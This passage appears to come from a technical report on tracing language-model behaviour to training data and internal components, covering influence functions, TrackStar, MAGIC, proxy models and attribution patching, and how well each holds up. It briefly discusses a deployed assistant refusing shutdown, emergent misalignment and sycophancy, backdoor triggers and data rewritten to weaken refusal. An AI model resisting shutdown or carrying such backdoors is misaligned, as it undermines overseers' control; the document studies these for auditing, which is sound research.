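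One result pointed to a weakness in the models. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a prompt about the first president of the United States, a text that named Washington before mentioning the office would have had almost no influence.

The study can't show why a deployed assistant refuses to be shut down. Its scores describe pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned and were smaller than the model that wrote the assistant's answers. Grosse and colleagues also analysed only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and searched only part of the training data. They usually didn't highlight sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the scores were wrong.

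### Gradients small enough to store

Comparing many queries at once does not shrink the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that reading them from disk was slower than recomputing them, so every new set of queries required another pass through the data. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) developed LoGra, a method that compresses the gradients enough to store them. They wanted to credit or pay the people whose data had trained a model, which requires scoring many outputs against the same data.

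LoGra is a form of random projection, which multiplies a long list of numbers by a random matrix to get a much shorter list. With a suitable matrix, the dot product of two shortened lists is close to that of the originals. The matrix needed to shorten a full gradient would be too large to use, so LoGra shortens the input activations and the output rates separately and then multiplies them together. If each is shortened to 64 numbers, the layer's shortened gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, however large the layer.

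*dattri-LLM* uses this size in its speed tests, which include a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 196 weight matrices. The shortened gradient for one example has about 800,000 numbers and takes up 1.6 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 15 gigabytes for the full gradient. The curvature matrices also shrink, which makes them far easier to invert.

TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines projection with several other corrections. It processes each gradient as follows:

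1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, taken from the optimiser's running average of squares. This has to come before projection, which mixes the entries together.
2. Shorten the gradient by random projection.
3. Correct for curvature, which TrackStar estimates from products of the shortened gradients.
4. Scale the result to a length of one, so that a text with an unusually large gradient doesn't rank highly for every query.

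After this, scoring a training text against a query takes a single dot product. Chang and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 365 million short texts, or 160 billion tokens, and traced the models' factual answers back to those texts. They compared each query with every candidate text, without first filtering by shared words. This avoids the main bias in the searches Grosse and colleagues used to save compute, though Chang and colleagues used a smaller model and compressed gradients.

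### Scale and cost in 2026

Two open-source libraries now let outside researchers run these methods without writing the software themselves. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first public implementation of TrackStar. On one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, it completed a plain gradient dot product for a 72-billion-parameter model. With EK-FAC, the limit was 14 billion parameters because uncompressed curvature matrices take up so much memory.

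*dattri-LLM* raised the limit to 110 billion parameters on four newer H200 GPUs, mainly by projecting gradients before estimating their curvature and by splitting the model across GPUs. With EK-FAC, it scored 84 sequences a second for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 for the largest, though each run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens. At those speeds, scoring the 365 million texts in Chang and colleagues' corpus would take four GPUs about 50 days with the smaller model and two years with the larger one. The work divides easily, so 400 GPUs could finish the two-year job in just over a week.

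| Work | Largest model | Training text scored | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | EK-FAC |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million texts, 160 billion tokens | TrackStar |
| *dattri-LLM* | 110 billion | 512 sequences, about 260,000 tokens (speed test) | EK-FAC with projected gradients |

Complete research projects take much more computing time than the speed tests suggest. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used Bergson's TrackStar to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, a model with public training data. They scored 5.68 million documents, or about 10.5 billion tokens, and used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one H200. At *dattri-LLM*'s test speed, processing that many tokens with a model of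 that size would take under 300 GPU-hours. But that test used a single query, while Matlin and colleagues used more than 17,000 and also ran experiments to check their results.

Matlin and colleagues found the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them within each of 576 combinations of topic and format. Three of the tests showed similar patterns, but the pattern for the fourth, a test of social reasoning, was very different. The researchers then made the model unlearn text from the combinations that scored highest for social reasoning. This reduced its accuracy on that test by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random text on the same topics did. For the other three tests, the effect was weak, absent or reversed. At this scale, attribution can identify kinds of text that matter to some abilities, but it provides only weak evidence about the influence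 of any single document.

### Tracing broad misalignment to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a developer can score every example and retrain the model to check the result. Choosing the query is harder, because a tendency to give malicious advice can show up in many different answers, and the gradient of any one answer also reflects its wording and subject.

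One solution is to sample several answers, have another language model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour, and weight the answers' gradients by those ratings. According to Quirke and colleagues, a 2025 study used this feature of Bergson to find the training data behind emergent misalignment in a fine-tuned model. Removing that data reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text.

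*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction in the model's activations as the query. Earlier work had found directions, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Concept Influence measures how strongly the activations point in the chosen direction while the model processes a sample answer. The gradient of that measurement replaces the query gradient in the influence formula, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

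Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on each one, scored every training example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the new models' answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

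Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on those examples alone made it stronger. Qwen's rating for evil was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but about ten times higher after training on the most influential examples. A few examples can therefore account for much of the harm. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than standard influence functions did across all four datasets and both traits, so a better query helps to find those examples.

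The experiments are weaker evidence for using gradients, because Kowal and colleagues also derived two methods that don't use them and need less compute. They first replaced the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product, and then dropped the terms that depend on how the parameters affect the activations. The resulting score, called the projection difference, is roughly the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt, measured along the trait's direction. The vector filter simplifies this further by using only the activations on the training answer.

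| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | Activations |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Activations and the model's own answers |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds, plus the curvature calculation | Gradients and curvature |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds, plus the curvature calculation | Gradients, activations and curvature |

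The methods that needed less compute often did about as well, and projection difference was the best at finding some of the data that made Qwen sycophantic. These methods were less reliable when the training data looked unlike the resulting behaviour. With the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. That dataset is probably the most relevant to gradient access, because a reader can see that bad medical advice is dangerous but would have no reason to suspect that a wrong sum could make a model malicious.

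The vector filter performed better on a more realistic dataset. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2-7B base model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of data that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. An outsider with access to activations could therefore do some of this work without gradients.

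Quirke and colleagues instead used MAGIC, a method that is more exact but needs more compute. It backpropagates through the entire training run, so the researcher has to control that run. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included hazardous biology and scored every token by how much it contributed to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

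### What a third party would need

Unlike TracIn and MAGIC, an influence function can work from the final model alone, without earlier checkpoints. It still requires three things, and for most closed models only the developer has them all:

- **Gradients.** The researcher needs the parameter gradient of the query and of every training example under consideration, either in full or after projection.
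- **Curvature statistics.** For EK-FAC, these come from backward passes on a sample of representative text; Kowal and colleagues used 5,000 examples. TrackStar also uses the optimiser's running averages.
- **The training data.** As with TracIn, a researcher without it can score only their own texts. Fully open releases such as *Olmo 3* (2025) include it, along with checkpoints from each stage of development.

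## Tests of whether influence estimates are right

Influence scores can be wrong even if the developer provides gradients, curvature statistics and training data. Researchers mainly check the scores either by retraining the model without some of its training examples to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, or by planting examples with a known property in the training data to see whether the method finds them.

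### Retraining and planted data

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the usual measure of how well influence estimates predict the effects of retraining. A researcher picks a random part of the training data to remove, often 1%, and adds up the influence scores of those examples to predict how the loss on a query will change. The researcher then retrains the model without them and records the actual change. After repeating this for many random subsets, the researcher calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. An LDS of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance. The size of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If a method predicts rises of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the actual rises are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its LDS is 1 even though each prediction is only a tenth of the actual rise.

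Retraining directly tests whether the examples caused the behaviour, but it takes a lot of compute and the results are noisy. Training twice on the same data produces two different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. No attribution method can predict that difference from the data, so even a perfect method would score below 1 unless the researcher averaged over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reduces the compute needed by correcting for this noise statistically.

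A planted-data check needs only one training run. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models further on invented encyclopedia articles, whose invented facts the models couldn't have learned anywhere else. It then asked questions about the articles and checked whether attribution methods traced each answer to the right one. But the check assumes that the planted examples are the most influential ones, and a method can pass it by matching words without measuring influence. *DataDignity* makes this harder by including decoy documents that a method must not select.

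### What influence functions estimate, and how they failed

Early checks of influence estimates against retraining gave poor results. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that in neural networks, influence functions often did not match the effect of removing examples and retraining. They much more closely matched a quantity the researchers named the proximal Bregman response function, which is the change described in the previous section, where the finished model is trained slightly further instead of retrained. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* examines five assumptions behind the influence function formula that are problematic for large modern networks.

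An influence score therefore describes how sensitive the finished model is to an example. Bae and colleagues argued that the score is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled data. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model would have been safe if its developer had left out a dataset. Grosse and colleagues showed that EK-FAC was competitive with iterative methods that need much more computation, but both approximate the same formula, so this doesn't show that the formula predicts the results of retraining.

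Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used planted data and found more basic failures. They mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on the mixtures. They recorded how often each method's top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was harmful. The planted examples clearly affected Llama 2, which complied with about 0.5% of harmful test requests after training on harmless data alone and about 90% after training on a mixture.

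Three of the methods use gradients: a plain gradient comparison, LiSSA, and DataInf, a faster approximation of the influence formula. The fourth, RepSim, compares the model's activations on two texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 2.

| Harmful share of the data | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
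| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

The gradient methods also did poorly at tracing backdoors, which are phrases that trigger a trained-in behaviour. When the data contained five triggers, the top-ranked example contained the right trigger 16 to 43% of the time, compared with 96 to 100% for RepSim. Li and colleagues blamed errors in approximating the curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in parameters doesn't always change behaviour.

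All three gradient methods did worse than picking an example at random, which would have been right 8% of the time (last row of the table). Another possible cause is that a few harmless examples had such large gradients that they ranked at the top for almost every query. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It compares several methods on 10,000 chat examples, 66 of them toxic, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. DataInf scored 0.152 and RepSim 0.404, but LESS, which compares the direction of gradients and ignores their length, scored 0.659. The model and task were different, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it shows that one gradient method can fail where another succeeds.

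### Controlled tests on pretraining data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar check on pretraining data, which is harder to control than a few hundred fine-tuning examples. They removed every sentence they could find with a chosen property, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the first model learned the property, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly. The properties were individual facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and four points of English grammar. The researchers used GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and each method scored about 5 million sentences.

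On average, the methods scored sentences with the property higher than other sentences, but the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property varied a lot. It was at most 86% for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other.

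BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query, provides a simple baseline. It found the reflexive sentences every time, matched the best influence method on question word order, and did worse on the rest. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar was the best on facts, and plain gradient comparison was the weakest, so correcting for curvature seems to help.

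Facts were difficult partly because the models didn't depend much on the sentences that stated them. Filtering reduced accuracy by only three to four percentage points, which left 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other that only the full model had learned. For these facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned only one. Sentences that mention only one half may still have influenced the answer, because frequent mentions of Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals. But 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as datelines. Sindlinger and colleagues attributed these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

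Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query without having the property. For example, the model might learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". Retraining can determine whether such sentences matter, but a planted-data check can't.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 points of grammar. They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences using EK-FAC, set aside those that a filter identified as direct examples, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency instead and retrained. The experiment used five sets of starting parameters, 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours,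 although each model had only 67 million parameters.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones did for all 15 points of grammar and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the drop from removing sentences that BM25 chose. Removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences were not just generally useful for learning English.

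This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of pretraining texts that matter, including texts that a person would not think to look for. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict the size of the effect. The largest drops tended to be for grammar that the models had barely learned, and the filters may have missed some direct examples.

### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

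Results for fine-tuning data are less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged abstention in four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then retrained each model with 2.5% of the data changed. In some runs they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, the changes whose effects influence scores are supposed to predict. In others they kept the instructions but rewrote the answers so that they either always abstained or always attempted an answer.

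Deleting or doubling examples had weak, unstable effects and sometimes moved behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting them changed abstention strongly in both directions, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. A second experiment tested whether the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused harmful requests. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841. "Supporting" examples are those whose influence scores predicted that they would encourage refusal.

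| Change | Supporting examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supporting examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the opposing ones made it slightly safer, the reverse of what the influence estimates predicted. Deleting either group gave the same score. On this test, rewriting the examples worked much better at weakening refusal than at strengthening it. On another safety test, rewriting the supporting examples to encourage refusal raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

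If rewriting examples succeeds, it shows that the ranking picked out examples relevant to the behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the influence formula's predictions, because rewriting an example changes its gradient. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a similar problem with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried many attribution methods on OLMo's fine-tuning data and found that deleting examples often had very little effect on broad behaviours, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue.

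Deletion did work for Kowal and colleagues, but the harm came from a distinct part of their datasets. Broad habits probably have many sources, including pretraining, so a model can still learn them from the remaining data after someone deletes the most influential examples. If so, an auditor can use influence scores to find data worth examining but can't assume that deleting it would fix the model.

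### Nearly exact influence at a high cost

Better calculation can remove much of the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) first removed the noise from training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produced the same model. They then predicted how that model would have turned out without some of the examples.

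MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the final loss on a query would change with each weight. It treats the whole training run as one long formula and backpropagates through it:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step, reload the parameters and batch from that step, and calculate how each example's weight affected the loss through that update.
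3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the update, including the optimiser's running averages.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC computes the exact slope at the original training set, without approximating the curvature. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of a small image classifier's training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned with LoRA, it scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, a method based on randomly projected gradients, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. It was less accurate when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data, because a slope describes small changes best.

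Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on the image classifier, EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But their compute barely grows with the number of queries, while a hundred MAGIC queries would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many queries at once. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weights of the data don't make the slope jump, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Starting the attribution after a few hundred training steps can fix this, but it leaves out the data used before then.

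Those experiments involved image classification and fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step MAGIC took back through training. Over 30,518 steps, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic, which only holds numbers up to about 10³⁸. As a result, almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the gradient fixed the overflow, but the LDS in two runs was only 0.17 and 0.22, close to chance.

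MAGIC did much better on short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 on four windows of 100 steps, taken before, during and after the model learned to solve the test problems. A plain gradient comparison at one checkpoint scored close to zero. In the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps with smaller batches lowered MAGIC's LDS to −0.08.

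Even accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. But the same kinds of text mattered across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were over twice as common among the most influential blocks as in the whole corpus. A model trained without worked examples solved none of the 200 test problems, while one trained without the same amount of random data solved 148. Matlin and colleagues also had to average over kinds of text to get interpretable scores, and these results suggest that such averages capture something that recurs from run to run.

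### Whether cheaper methods give the same ranking

Some outside researchers could do without gradients if activations, text embeddings or word searches produced similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's activations, embeddings from separate models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and had each method rank 1,000 documents from each dataset.

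Methods agreed moderately within a family but little across families. Gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy is 50%, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. This test is easy to pass because it fits a separate weight for each query. The weight can be negative, so a method that ranked every document in reverse order would also pass.

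A word search is therefore not a quick way to approximate a gradient ranking, although it may find relevant texts. The study had no retraining results to compare the rankings with, so it doesn't show which family of methods is right. Because the rankings differ, an audit's findings may depend on the choice of method, and an auditor or developer who wanted a particular answer could choose a method that gave it.

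### Proxy models and imitation

Researchers can also avoid using the frontier model's gradients by studying a smaller proxy model trained on the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data affects small and large language models in similar ways. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Across the datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computing power. On some tests, this was true even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses.

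The match was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, particularly for the smallest model, which used 370 times less computing power. These experiments also compared whole datasets, and Khaddaj and colleagues tested the influence of individual examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, using a proxy 1,000 times smaller reduced the LDS only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, but neither the proxy nor the large model predicted retraining well.

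A different approach is to compute some gradients from the real model and train a small model to imitate the resulting rankings. Influcoder does this with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Kachler and colleagues first used a LoRA adapter on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to compute how closely the gradients of training examples and queries matched in direction. They then trained a 68-million-parameter encoder so that the similarity between its outputs for two texts matched the similarity between the texts' gradients. The encoder scored new examples 35 times faster than LoGra did on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 18 times faster than LoGra on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy.

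With as few as 300 training examples, the encoder estimated the larger model's gradient rankings better than the smaller Qwen models did. On the toxicity test described earlier, it scored 0.646, just below LESS at 0.659, and took about six minutes including setup, compared with 80 minutes for LESS. But it did much worse on kinds of data absent from its training set. It was also trained to reproduce a gradient comparison without a curvature correction, so it could match the results of retraining better than that comparison does only by chance. Someone with access to the original model still has to compute the gradients used to train the encoder.

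Substitute models can help answer broad questions, such as whether a source of data tends to improve an ability. They are much less suitable for explaining why a particular frontier model behaves as it does. If the ranking of individual training examples by influence changes with the random seed, researchers can't reliably use a different model to identify which examples shaped the deployed one.

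A small proxy can also miss behaviour that depends on scale. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues used had 760 million parameters, so their results don't show what happens at frontier size. The shutdown and translation examples from Grosse and colleagues showed very different patterns in small and large models, so a small proxy would have misled an auditor about both.

Some effects, such as subliminal learning, can depend on a model's starting parameters as well as its data. A proxy with different starting parameters from the teacher's could therefore train on numbers the teacher generated and show almost no sign of the teacher's preference.

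The most practical limit is access to training data. The proxies in these studies trained on the same data as the larger models, but developers of closed models rarely release theirs. A third party can train a proxy on public text, but it won't show behaviour that comes from the developer's private examples or undisclosed training methods.

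## Tracing an output to parts of the input and of the model

Some gradient methods estimate how much each word of a prompt, or each component inside the model, contributed to one output. They require only the model and the prompt, not training data.

### Input gradients and where they fail

The simplest of these methods takes the gradient of an output with respect to the input, as in the saliency maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2013. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), such maps are often noisy and don't sharply pick out the relevant parts. For a language model, the output is usually the log-probability of one token. A common way to give each word a single score is to multiply each number in its embedding by the matching gradient entry and add the products.

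A gradient can be zero even for the input that determined the result. Suppose a moderation model's toxicity score equals x, the total strength of the insults in a message, until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. A message with x = 2 gets the top score entirely because of its insults. But a slightly milder message would get the same score, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero.

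Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, called integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They choose a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. They then average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the line

With a baseline of 0, four evenly spaced points on the line are x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the score. Several inputs all move along the line together, and their attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Real networks need more points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a range of 20 to 300 points to get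 within 5% of the exact value.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a mildly rude message with x = 1, the attribution would be zero, because the score is the same at both ends of the line. Integrated gradients also don't show how inputs interact. With a baseline of zero, if an output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, each input gets an attribution of one half. Each would also get one half if the output were their average, although in the product neither input has any effect when the other is zero.

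The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients were the only method to satisfy a set of reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfy. These proofs concern the mathematical properties of the scores, so experiments are needed to test whether the scores help anyone understand a particular model.

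### Tests of input attributions

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests that any explanation of a trained model should pass. In the first, the researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the second, the researcher trains a model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real task. The explanation should change substantially in both cases.

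Some methods produced much the same picture regardless of the model or the data. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to edge detectors, which outline the objects in an image without any training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a model that classified digits no better than chance. The plain gradient changed a great deal when the weights were random. Input times gradient changed less, and the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, probably because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

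Passing the weight test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the test and again found the plain gradient among the most sensitive methods, but warned that this did not make it faithful. A larger model does not guarantee a better explanation either, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found for vision models.

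To test an attribution method on a language model, researchers usually mask the words it scores highest and measure how much the output changes. *DMDIntel* (2026) ran this test on several tasks, including hate-speech detection. Integrated gradients found explicit slurs, and masking them lowered accuracy sharply, but the method often missed words whose importance depended on context. On Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its own method beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients at finding the crucial words for factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment.

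Such rankings depend partly on how researchers mask the text. In one common test, a word's score sets the probability of keeping or removing it, so a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a word caused the output, though input attributions are useful for finding words to check.

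### Attribution patching

To find which components matter to an output, researchers use activation patching. They take two similar prompts, for example one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other asking the same about Beijing. They run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the second, and record how much less likely the answer "Spain" becomes. This measures the component's effect directly, but each component needs its own run. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

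Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = (new value − old value) × gradient

One forward pass on each prompt gives the two values, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The two-parameter model from the first section shows how accurate the estimate is. Its activation was 6, its loss was 4, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation was −2. With an input of 1 instead of 2, the activation would be 3. The estimated change in the loss from replacing 6 with 3 is (3 − 6) × (−2) = 6. The actual change is 8.25, because the output falls to 1.5 and the loss rises to 12.25.

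Multiplying by the change in activation also removes the gradient's dependence on how scale is divided between the two weights, which is arbitrary. Changing the weights from 3 and 0.5 to 1 and 1.5 would leave the output the same for every input, but the activation would be 2 and its gradient −6. The activation would look three times as important from its gradient alone, but the patching estimate would still be (1 − 2) × (−6) = 6. Parameter gradients have no such correction. They are −4 and −24 in the original model but −12 and −8 in the rewritten one, so the larger gradient moves from the second parameter to the first. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses this to test whether a conclusion drawn from parameter gradients survives such rewriting.

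### Known failures and the corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which also affects input gradients and is common in attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others, then divides a total weight of 1 among those other tokens. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.999, and patching that token's key would lower its raw score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall to about 0.99, but it falls to about 0.04.

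The other cause is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient-based estimate of the reduction is 5% too large, the estimated total effect is 0.025, a twentieth of the true one.

AtP* is a version of attribution patching that corrects for each:

- For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes, for all the heads together.
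- For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. When it blocks a layer that carries one of the two opposing effects, the other becomes visible.

In tests on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any method without gradients, and AtP* improved on it further. Kramár and colleagues included the computation needed to confirm each candidate by activation patching, so false positives mattered little. They were mainly concerned with missed components, which could be found only by testing every component. Cancellation varied from prompt to prompt, so correcting for it was less necessary when results were averaged over many prompts. The study ranked components but did not check whether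 the estimated effect sizes were right.

### How large the remaining errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the component itself. The curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature made the estimates worse.

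Zhang and Wang's own correction adds half the curvature of the output along the change, which takes one more backward pass. In the small model above, this adds 2.25 to the estimate of 6, giving exactly 8.25. The output of a real network curves in more complicated ways, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to identify who received something in a sentence about two people.

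| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

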